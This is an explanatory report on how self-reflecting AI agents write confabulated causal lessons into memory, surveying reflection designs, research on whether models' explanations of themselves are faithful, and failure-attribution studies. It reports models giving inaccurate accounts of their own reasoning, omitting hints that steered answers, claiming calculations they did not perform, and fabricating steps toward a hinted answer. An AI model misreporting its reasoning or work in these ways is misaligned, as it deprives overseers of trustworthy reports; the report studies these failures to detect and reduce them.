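# Wrong causal lessons in the memory of self-reflecting AI agents: how they form, accumulate and can be detected

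## How an agent writes lessons from its own runs

A language model keeps nothing from a finished task, because its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change and the text of the task is no longer in its input when the next one starts. Many AI agents (here, language models that act over several steps through tools or some other environment) work around this with written advice. After a task, a model writes down why the task went well or badly, and the system stores the text for the agent to read before later tasks. The explanation is often a guess. When it is wrong, the agent works from bad advice in later tasks, and more advice is then written based on the results.

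### The loop, with an invented example

Suppose an agent exports a company's records every night (the case is invented). The server hands out records in batches, called pages, and the agent chooses how large a page to request. One night the loop goes like this:

1. The agent acts. It requests a large page and the request times out, meaning that no answer arrives within the permitted wait. This one attempt at the task is a *run*, and the system stores a *log* of it: the actions, the server's responses, the times and the result.
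2. An *outcome signal* arrives. That is whatever tells the system that a run succeeded or failed, such as a test, a user's verdict or a grade from another model. Here a check finds the export incomplete.
3. A model explains. It reads the log and the outcome signal and puts into words why the run failed, a step known as *reflection*.
4. The system stores the resulting *lesson*: "large pages cause time-outs; always use small pages".
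5. The next night the system searches its store for lessons that fit the new task and copies them into the agent's input.
6. The agent acts again, now with small pages, and the new run produces a new log, a new signal and perhaps a new lesson.

The lesson is wrong because half of all requests fail during the server's nightly backup, whatever the page size. The backup does not appear in the log of that one run.

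The eight-word lesson contains an event (a request for a large page timed out), a cause (the page's size caused the timeout), a scope (always, so at any hour and for any export) and a recommendation (use small pages). The agent observed only the event. The lesson's *attribution* is its causal claim, that this factor produced that outcome. A model supplied the attribution, along with the scope and the recommendation that rest on it.

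Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, has goals $g_t$, reads the relevant part $R$ of its memory $M_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. The update $U$ then builds the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any signal of success $r_t$. Each action therefore depends on memory and also changes it, and Du concludes that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps afterwards.

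### Raw runs and the advice drawn from them

Du also borrows four terms from cognitive science. Working memory is whatever currently fits in the model's input. Episodic memory holds records of particular events, and semantic memory holds general facts. *Procedural memory* holds knowledge of how to do things, which for an agent means the lessons, workflows and skills it reads before acting. The export lesson belongs to procedural memory, and the log of the failed export belongs to episodic memory.

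Some systems deliberately store episodes and procedures separately. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory of this kind for teams of agents. Each episode records the task, time, actions, context and outcome, while each procedure holds a title, the advice and links to the episodes behind it. The system turns episodes into procedures through *consolidation*, the rewriting or merging of stored runs and lessons into shorter, general advice. The links matter because a procedure is a conclusion and the episodes are its evidence. If the system deletes the episode, nobody can later check at what hour the large page timed out.

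Agents also perform somewhat worse with abstract advice than with complete runs. In *Memp*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave agents complete past runs, scripts that a model had abstracted from those runs, or both. On the test tasks of ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time without memory, 56% with scripts, 74% with complete runs and 78% with both. The order was the same for two other models. All the source runs were correct runs from a training set, so the abstraction lost something useful even though no model had to explain a failure. Developers still abstract runs because complete ones are long and full of irrelevant detail.

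### What the main designs store

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the loop. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns a failing score into a short piece of advice. The Actor then retries the same task with that advice in its input. Memory holds only the last one to three of these reflections. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that still uses this method, reflecting after each zero score and keeping at most three reflections.

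In one reflection that Shinn and colleagues print, the model's explanation fits the log only loosely. The agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug at desk 1, where both objects stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. After the failure, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and added that the lamp was on desk 1. The next attempt succeeded. But the log suggests that the main error was overlooking the lamp at desk 1, not searching in the wrong order. The advice probably helped because it recorded where the lamp was, whether or not its diagnosis was right.

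Reflexion's advice stays with one task, but *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries advice over to new tasks. Its agent practises on training tasks, retrying its failures as in Reflexion, and saves the raw run of every attempt. A model then compares failed and successful runs at the same task and looks for patterns across successes at different tasks. It uses these comparisons to edit a separate list of general insights, and it can also vote on the insights. For a new task, the agent reads the whole list together with the most similar successful runs.

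The pairing lets the model compare a failed run with a second run. Zhao and colleagues also fed Reflexion-style reflections into the same step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the success rate then fell from 39% to 29%, close to the 28% of an agent without memory. They suspect that hallucinations in some reflections misled the model that wrote the insights.

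The system in *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) learns only from successful runs, so it doesn't have to explain failures. It stores workflows, each of which describes a goal and lists the steps that reach it. Placeholders replace specific details, so "dry cat food" becomes a product name. Later workflows build on earlier ones. For example, the system extended a workflow for finding a place by name into one for finding its zip code. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes learning only from successes as a weakness, because the system cannot learn from failures, recoveries or wasteful runs. The stored workflows also still make causal claims, because recording a run's steps as the way to reach a goal credits those steps with the success.

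In *ReasoningBank* (2025), Ouyang, Yan and colleagues explicitly instruct the model to analyse why a run succeeded or, after a failure, to reflect on the causes and write preventive advice. Each run yields up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The system adds these to its memory without pruning, and for each new task it retrieves, by default, the items from the single most similar past task. On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. But when Ouyang and colleagues added failures to another memory method, Agent Workflow Memory, its score dropped from 44.4% to 42.2%.

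ExpeL and ReasoningBank prompt the model to keep its advice general and leave out the particulars of the run. This makes the advice reusable, but it also pushes the model to broaden a claim that may be based on one observation. For example, "a large page timed out last night" could become "always use small pages".

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called ACE, in which a Generator does the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the run, and a Curator turns them into short entries for a "playbook". Each entry has an identifier and counters of how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges the new entries into the playbook, so that no model rewrites the whole playbook and loses detail. The paper also describes removing duplicates and pruning entries, but according to *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), the current implementation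 only appends entries and does not prune effectively.

The instructions for ACE's Reflector require it to identify "root causes" and include a worked example. In the example, an agent had to total some payments between roommates, but it guessed who the roommates were from keywords in the payment descriptions and got 79 instead of 1,068. The sample answer attributes the error to this guessing and names the contact list as the proper source. That attribution is well supported, because the Reflector can compare the agent's code with a correct solution and read a test report. Zhang and colleagues also run ACE without correct solutions, in which case the Reflector must infer causes from execution feedback alone.

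| Design | What it stores | Failures | Who or what judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | One to three reflections on the current task | Yes, only failures | Exact match, a hand-written rule, self-written tests or a model |
| ExpeL | A pool of raw runs and a list of insights | Yes, paired with successes | The environment |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Workflows: a goal and its steps | No | A model, when no annotated examples exist |
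| ReasoningBank | Up to three items per run, plus the run | Yes | The same model that runs the agent |
| ACE | A playbook of separate entries | Yes | Tests and correct answers where available, otherwise execution feedback |

### Who judges success

The quality of a lesson is limited by the signal that indicates whether the run succeeded, and several of these systems produce that signal themselves. The judge used by Ouyang and colleagues matched the true results 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When they simulated judges of different accuracy, the agent's success rate was similar with judges that were 70% to 90% accurate and highest with one that was 100% accurate.

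Reflection did more harm in other tests. Reflexion's programming agent writes its own tests, and on a set of Python problems called MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed them were wrong. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, while GPT-4 without it scored 80.1%. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, Shinn and colleagues had the model reflect without any tests. Its accuracy was 52%, against 60% for the same model with no reflection. Zhang and colleagues found mixed results when ACE learned during the test without correct answers. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on FiNER, which involves labelling terms in financial documents, but results improved on a second financial benchmark. They warn that misleading signals can pollute the stored advice.

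Even with a perfect judge, the agent must still do the hardest part and work out which of its many actions caused the result. Shinn and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. In the export example, the outcome signal correctly marks the export as incomplete, but it contains no information about page size, so the model has to get the cause from somewhere else.

### Why developers want this

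Because the approach needs no retraining, it works with commercial models whose weights are inaccessible, and it usually costs less than retraining an open-weight model. The advice is plain text, and Zhao and colleagues stress that users can inspect, change or delete an insight. Behavior learned in training is hard to edit this way because it is spread over billions of weights. Advice can also transfer between models. Fang and colleagues found that procedural memory built by a stronger model helped a weaker one.

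Being able to read a lesson isn't enough to check it, though. Someone who opens the export agent's memory can see exactly what the lesson claims, but not that a backup was running.

The reported gains are large, though mostly on models that are now well behind the frontier. Reflexion's agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated attempts. ExpeL raised success on the same benchmark from 40% to 59% with a single attempt per task. Agent Workflow Memory reached 35.5% on WebArena's 812 tasks, compared with 23.5% for the earlier system it built on, and ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% on slightly fewer of those tasks. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps such as email, ACE averaged 59.4% with correct solutions available during learning and 57.2% without them, compared with 42.4% for the plain agent.

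Such figures vary when researchers repeat the runs, and they measure a whole memory at once, so the average can rise even when many entries are false. Zhang and colleagues tested this on FiNER by telling the Reflector to write harmful advice at regular intervals. When it did so at every fifth step, accuracy still reached 76.1%, compared with 78.3% for the clean version and 70.7% for the model without ACE. Accuracy fell below that of the model without ACE, to 66.7%, only when the Reflector wrote harmful advice at every step. This suggests that the method is robust, but also that a developer who watches only the average could miss a good deal of bad advice. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an individual entry can do harm when an agent replays a skill drawn from one successful run in a situation that the skill no longer fits.

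## What makes a causal lesson confabulated

The lesson "large pages cause time-outs" implies that if the export agent had requested a small page that night, with the same server, hour and data, the request would probably have gone through. Philosophers call a claim like this, about something that never happened, a counterfactual. Every attribution implies one: if the factor had been different and everything else had stayed the same, the outcome would probably have been different.

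The word "probably" needs some care, because a failed request may succeed on a second try by luck. During the backup every request has an even chance, so if someone could set the page size that night and leave the rest alone, the comparison would be:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{small page}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{large page}) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$$

Page size made no difference, so the attribution to it is false. If requests made while the backup isn't running nearly always succeed, moving the export to another hour raises the chance of success from 0.5 to almost 1, and the backup is a real cause.

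This reading has a known weakness when a run has two faults and either alone would have stopped it. If the password had expired and the disk was full, correcting only one fault would not have changed the outcome, so on a strict reading neither was a cause. A sensible lesson from such a run would include both faults.

### The definition and its neighbours

An attribution is *confabulated* when a model makes it up to fill a gap and states it as known, although the evidence available to the model does not support it. That evidence includes the log, the outcome signal, the task's instructions, any earlier runs the model can read, and general knowledge from training. General knowledge can justify suspecting page size, since large pages often time out, but it can't establish what happened on this server.

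No exact threshold of support separates a finding from a confabulation; the test is whether the lesson's wording is more confident than the evidence allows. Suppose the timeout has only two candidate explanations, "large pages always time out here" and "half of all requests fail at this hour", and they are equally likely beforehand. The timeout was certain under the page-size explanation and had a probability of 0.5 under the other, so Bayes' rule gives page size a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. That is high enough to justify trying small pages tomorrow but too low to justify writing "always", and every further rival explanation lowers it.

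Under this definition, a confabulated attribution may turn out to be true. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) uses a narrower term, "memory confabulation", for false beliefs that an agent writes into its reflections and keeps acting on even though the task contradicts them. To count cases, it uses a simple proxy, whether a reflection names the object the task is about. The wider definition is easier to apply. When a model writes a lesson, often nobody can tell whether the stated cause is false, but anyone with the log can check whether something in it supports the claim.

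A lie requires an intent to deceive. In *Confabulation*, the neuropsychologist Moscovitch describes brain-injured patients who give false accounts without that intent and without noticing that they are false, and calls this "honest lying". Deception would be worth considering if the export agent's working notes had mentioned the backup and the lesson had still blamed page size, but the example shows no sign of it.

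Hallucination is the broader term for content that a model invents. Dixit and colleagues distinguish confabulation by its duration, since a hallucination is typically an error in a single output while a confabulated reflection enters memory and shapes later attempts. The invented content can also differ. A model that reports an error message the server never sent has hallucinated an event. In the export lesson, the timeout and the large page are both real and appear in the log, and the model invented only the link between them.

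A reasonable inference can also be wrong. Suppose the agent had made ten requests during the backup, and all five large ones had failed while all five small ones had succeeded. If every request had a one-half chance of failing, this pattern would occur by luck once in 1,024 times. A model that blamed page size would be mistaken, but it would have had good evidence and would not have confabulated.

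A sound lesson can still lead to a mistake. "Large pages time out on the old server" may be true and well supported, but the memory system may copy it into the agent's input for a job on the new server. The fault then lies in the retrieval or in the agent's use of the lesson.

### Four hard cases

A lesson can give the right advice for the wrong reason. Suppose the agent writes "export at five in the morning, because the network is quieter then". The advice works because the backup has finished by five, but the agent never measured the network. The attribution is confabulated even though every later run succeeds. The wrong reason starts to matter when something changes. If an administrator moves the backup to five, an agent that relies on this lesson will look for a network problem. The Reflexion agent's advice about the desk lamp is a real example of much the same problem.

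A causal lesson can be confabulated even if it is true. Suppose the model writes "the server was running a backup", with nothing in the log to suggest it, and happens to be right. The model would have written the same sentence on a night without a backup, so being right once is no reason to trust its next lesson. A true lesson may do no harm by itself, but a developer has to decide whether to rely on the process that writes all of them.

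The lesson "The request timed out; page size is one possible cause, not yet tested" is not confabulated, because it admits uncertainty and claims no more than the model could know. However, a later rewrite may drop the qualification, and if a model adds "possibly" to every lesson, readers cannot tell weak claims from strong ones.

*A true cause stated too broadly.* Suppose large pages time out on a server during backups, and an agent tests this properly but then writes "always use small pages". The evidence supports the cause during backups, but not a rule for all conditions. This is better called overgeneralisation than confabulation, because the lesson only needs its conditions restored, whereas a confabulated cause has to be tested or removed.

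### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists found the same pattern in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

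They also describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, whose subjects had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Maier casually set one cord swinging, and subjects typically found the solution, which was to swing a cord as a pendulum, within 45 seconds. When questioned, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some subjects had earlier seen a different cue, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had shown to be useless. These subjects all credited the useless cue and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

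Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons judge which cause would be plausible, using theories partly taken from their culture, instead of recalling the mental process. In an experiment testing this, participants read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as the applicant's looks and academic record, and then said how much each detail had affected their opinion. Observers who had only a summary of these details guessed their effects. For judgments of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much the participants liked the applicant, their reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the observers did about equally badly.

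So even the accurate reports gave no sign of self-observation, because people were right where the common theory was right. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess, which is a useful standard for models too. They also predict that people will feel sure of an explanation when the candidate causes are few, noticeable and plausible, and have accompanied the outcome before. None of those conditions requires the cause to be real. They add that people should be especially poor at noticing context and things that did not happen. The export log has a similar bias, since it records the page size and omits the backup.

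The studies have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson concede. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. The experiments do not show that people can never report their reasons accurately. Psychologists argued over this for years. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with their critics Ericsson and Simon as typical of the polarised views on introspection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the article's legacy mixed because researchers cited it constantly, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work.

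People can also confuse what they thought with what they saw. *Fact and fantasy* (Johnson, Taylor and Raye, 1977) varied how often people saw each item and how often they were tested on it. The more often people recalled an item, the more often they thought they had seen it. Johnson later called the ability to tell real events from imagined ones *reality monitoring*. The memory researcher Jon Simons explains in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that memories are not labelled as real or imagined, so people judge from features such as the amount of perceptual detail.

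An agent's memory could carry such a tag, because software can store an observation and an inference in separate fields. But most of the designs described earlier put both into one piece of prose.

### "Why I did it" and "why it failed"

The human experiments concern people's reasons for their own choices. A lesson may contain a similar claim about the model's reasons, such as "I requested a large page because I was trying to finish quickly". The statement "the export failed because the page was too large" is instead about the server, and its truth doesn't depend on who sent the request.

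A log can settle much of the question of why an attempt failed. It may hold the exact error, the time, and other requests that succeeded or failed under similar conditions. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the task's rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it performed the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. The paper uses the term Self-Confirmation Trap for cases where a stored lesson supports an error in this way. Anyone who compares the rejected payment with the rules can see the real cause. The export case is harder because the log leaves out the backup, but a fuller log, or a few requests at other hours, would settle it.

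The same log provides little evidence about "why I did it". The computation that selected a large page happened inside the network, and the log records only its results. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and a system can store that text, but it is also the model's own account and may omit factors that affected the choice. Checking it requires an experiment, such as changing one part of the input to see whether the choice changes, or altering the model's internal state. If another model writes the reflection, it has to infer the reason from outside, as the observers in Nisbett and Wilson's work did.

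Many lessons mix verifiable and unverifiable claims. For example, "I failed because I did not check the units carefully" contains a claim about the model's diligence that nobody can verify. Writing "The form asks for metres and the submitted value was in feet" instead keeps the useful part of the lesson, and a reader can check it in seconds.

### What a model's account of itself is worth

Researchers call a model's explanation of its own answer faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can omit an influence that steered the answer. In later experiments that hid hints to the answer in the prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority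 of their reasoning texts, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ greatly from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written,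 but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of people, who also drew their explanations from a shared stock.

The same work also found that the model, when given a hard calculation and a hint about the answer, sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that led to the hinted result. This failure is closer to reflection, in which the model also knows the outcome and must explain how it came about, although the experiment did not involve agents or stored lessons.

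Newer evidence is more favourable to models than the addition case suggests. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different question. They gave 18 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers, where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions:

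$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, the score would be 6/30, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Nisbett and Wilson set roughly this standard for awareness, and their human subjects did not meet it.

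The explanations still achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and in 5% to 15% of cases an explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes.

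Other researchers look for introspection inside the network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) requires that a self-report be correct and that the behaviour's true cause produced it, a property the paper calls grounding. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds that the cause must influence the report internally, so a model that infers something was odd from reading its own earlier output has not introspected. A reflection written from a log would fail that condition even if it were entirely true.

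Training models to report on themselves does not automatically ground their reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models given ordinary training on correct reports scored high but failed tests in which researchers intervened on the internal signals. The models had apparently learned some other route to the right answers, which makes this another case of a correct guess without evidence. Training that included such interventions improved the reports, particularly on unfamiliar data.

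*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the result that most resembles a confabulated lesson. Lederman and Mahowald added a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as bread, to the internal state of two large open models, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. When the pattern was added at the most favourable point in the network, one of the models, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers, compared with none in 30 trials without an injection. But it named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and about three quarters of its 4,733 wrong answers were "apple". The model apparently detected that something was unusual and then filled in the content with a common, concrete word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

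Some of those detections may come from a general tendency to say yes. Under one injection setting, the same model claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It detected injections more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think part of the effect is real.

The results are mixed overall, as *Agentic Large Language Models* also concludes. In one experiment in that survey, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same thing twice, so an unfaithful explanation in a single run proves little. The results suggest that models have some access to their own workings,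 but too little for an unchecked self-report to serve as evidence of a cause.

Claims about the world can be just as unreliable, even when the evidence is in the model's input. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among several people or films with short profiles, and to say what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi checked the specific complaints against the profiles and found that about 32% were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

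Rastogi tested whether a missing fact had really driven the choice by inserting the fact and asking again. In one set of three models, adding the fact shifted the choice to the edited option more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. A second set of models showed no clear effect. In the strongest result, the irrelevant sentence also moved choices more when it was placed in the profile the model had complained about than in one it had not mentioned. The stated reasons seem to have mattered sometimes, but the experiment could not cleanly separate their effect from that of the extra text.

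### Is "confabulation" the right word?

There is a good case against calling these lessons confabulated. In medicine, confabulation is a symptom of damage to memory, whereas a model that writes a lesson usually has the full log in its input. Moscovitch argues that patients who confabulate fail to search and check their memories properly, and nobody has shown that language models have a similar fault. Calling confabulation "honest lying" also implies a speaker who can be sincere. Finally, Moscovitch reports that patients usually confabulate simply by trying to relate their experiences, not by trying to fill a gap.

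Moscovitch also describes secondary confabulations, which do fill gaps, and this weakens the last objection. One patient, married for over 30 years, said he had been married for four months. When asked how he could have four grown children, he replied that they were adopted. He had to account for a fact and produced a cause that fitted it. A model told that an export failed is in much the same position. Moscovitch adds that many confabulations are coherent and commonplace, and that doctors discover them only by asking relatives or comparing what the patient says on different occasions. Similarly, a plausible lesson looks normal until someone compares it with the log.

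The alternative terms also have problems. Anthropic uses "confabulate" for a plausible but untrue answer, and elsewhere uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" for a model that claims to have done a calculation when its internals show no trace of one. Frankfurt's term implies that the model is indifferent to the truth, which no log could establish. "Unsupported attribution" is accurate, but it would also cover a tentative guess. "Confabulated" is acceptable as long as it describes how a claim relates to its evidence and implies nothing about memory damage or sincerity.

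Calling a lesson "confabulated", a medical term, may also put too much of the blame on the model. Moscovitch's patient could have said that he did not know, whereas ACE's Reflector is instructed to identify root causes and so has to name something.

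## Wrong causes written when feedback does not show what failed

When the only feedback on a thirty-step run is "failed", the fault could lie in any step, in several together, or in something missing from the log. Even if exactly one step was at fault and all thirty were equally likely, identifying it would take $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits of information, while a pass/fail result supplies at most one bit.

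Suppose two candidate causes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, would each have made the run fail for certain. Bayes' rule then gives:

$$\frac{P(c_1 \mid \text{fail})}{P(c_2 \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid c_1)}{P(\text{fail} \mid c_2)} \cdot \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

If two possible causes predict a failure equally well, observing the failure doesn't change their relative odds. Unless other evidence in the log favors one, a model that names a cause is relying on which seemed more plausible before the run. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the same evidence fits several explanations equally well.

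### How much the log helps

A log often rules out some candidate causes, because it may contain an error message or a plainly wrong action, but finding the decisive step is still hard for recent models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models transcripts of failed runs and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, picked the same step as human labellers in 43% to 52% of short runs (9 steps on average) and 25% to 39% of long runs (29 steps on average).

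Small open models seem to encode information that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, and it found the labelled step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14%. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not.

A failure is hard to diagnose partly because there may be no single step that caused it. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people with experience of debugging agent systems first labelled failed runs independently. Their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They settled the remaining cases by discussion. *DoVer* (2025) traces some of the ambiguity to sessions in which the agent tries several approaches, each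 with its own fatal error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks models for a set of plausible steps, with a reason for each, instead of a single answer.

Most lesson-writing prompts do not allow for such a set. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reprints, with small adaptations, the instruction that ReasoningBank's released code sends after a failure, which includes the sentence "You must first reflect and think why the trajectory failed". The format for the resulting lessons has no field for evidence, and the instruction does not explicitly allow the answer that the cause is unknown. A model could still give that answer, but the instruction encourages it to name the most plausible cause available. Nakayashiki also tried a version that lets the model answer that nothing needs to change, an option that matters when a sound decision has failed by chance.

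### Reflections about the wrong object

Dixit and colleagues looked for bad diagnoses in the logs that Shinn and colleagues published with Reflexion. The logs cover up to 15 attempts by GPT-3.5 Turbo at each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, each in its own environment. The outcome signal was only success or failure, although during an attempt the simulator returned "Nothing happens" when an action had no effect. In 50 environments, the agent failed at least once and wrote at least one reflection.

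To find agents that kept writing the same thing, Dixit and colleagues defined the Reflection Repetition Rate:

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\left|\{\, r_i : i \geq 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \geq 0.85 \,\}\right|}{|M| - 1}$$

Here $M$ holds the reflections $r_0, r_1, \ldots$ for one environment, and $\mathrm{sim}$ scores how much of two texts matches, from 0 to 1. The numerator counts the reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If the rate is 0.5 or more, Dixit and colleagues call the environment frozen, meaning its memory has stopped changing.

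Suppose the export agent has failed five times and written five reflections. The second matches the first at 0.91, the third matches no earlier reflection above 0.40, the fourth matches the second at 0.88, and the fifth matches the fourth at 0.84. Two of the four later reflections pass the threshold, so the rate is 0.5 and the memory counts as frozen. If the fifth had scored 0.85, the rate would have been 0.75.

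The rate is easy to compute because it needs only the stored text, but it measures repetition, not error. It would be 1 for an agent that correctly blamed the backup every night in the same words, and 0 for an agent that invented a new cause every night.

Sixteen of the 50 environments were frozen. They took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for the other 34, and the rank correlation between repetition and the number of attempts was 0.81. The formula produces some of that correlation, because an agent that solves an environment after a single reflection has no earlier reflection to repeat. The average of 1.5 implies that the agent solved about half or more of the 34 after a single reflection.

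Dixit and colleagues then checked whether the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen environments mentioned the task's object, and none did. In one environment the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, and all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In others the reflections mentioned the right destination but the wrong object.

Dixit and colleagues blame pass/fail feedback, which leaves the model to invent a diagnosis. But sparse feedback can't explain this mistake, because the task description appeared at the start of every attempt and specified which object the agent had to move. If the finding is correct, the model ignored evidence it had rather than guessing among causes that the evidence left open. Copying from earlier reflections may have contributed, since Reflexion's reflection model reads them before writing a new one.

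### Removing the memory, or adding a parser

To test whether the reflections did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen environments, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two in one attempt each, compared with 7 and 8 attempts in the original runs. It did not solve the other 14 within the ten attempts allowed. Dixit and colleagues conclude that memory had caused the delay in the two solved environments and that the rest were too hard for the model.

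The rerun shows that the agent could solve those two tasks without memory, but it does not show that memory had held it back. The first attempt in each original run also began with an empty memory, and it failed. Dixit and colleagues had picked these environments for their repeated reflections, so they were mostly slow ones. A task that went unusually badly once will tend to go better the next time, regardless of what changes. A fair comparison would run the same version of the model many times with the memory and many times without it.

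Dixit and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the reflections. In the first, the model had to quote the failed step before giving a root cause and a plan, and the agent solved the same two environments as it did with no memory. The second used a parser, a short program that searches the log for fixed patterns, to find actions that had drawn the reply "Nothing happens" and actions that the agent kept repeating. The system then added these actions to the reflection prompt.

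With the parser, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 environments, one more than with no memory. In the additional environment, the task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Once the parser had identified the action that did nothing, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded.

The parser may be only partly responsible for the 86%. The new prompt also restated the task on its own line and included instructions to name the exact objects from the log and not to invent an interpretation. But it required one sentence on why each action had failed. "Nothing happens" gives no reason, so the model still had to guess. Dixit and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the simulator should explain why an action did nothing.

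The same approach did little for programming. Dixit and colleagues applied it to four frozen problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and added the failing test and error type to the prompt. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, gaining one and losing another. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on its first attempt, before writing any reflection, and these counted as zero. On the two problems where it wrote reflections, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

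### How did the agent succeed with the wrong object in memory?

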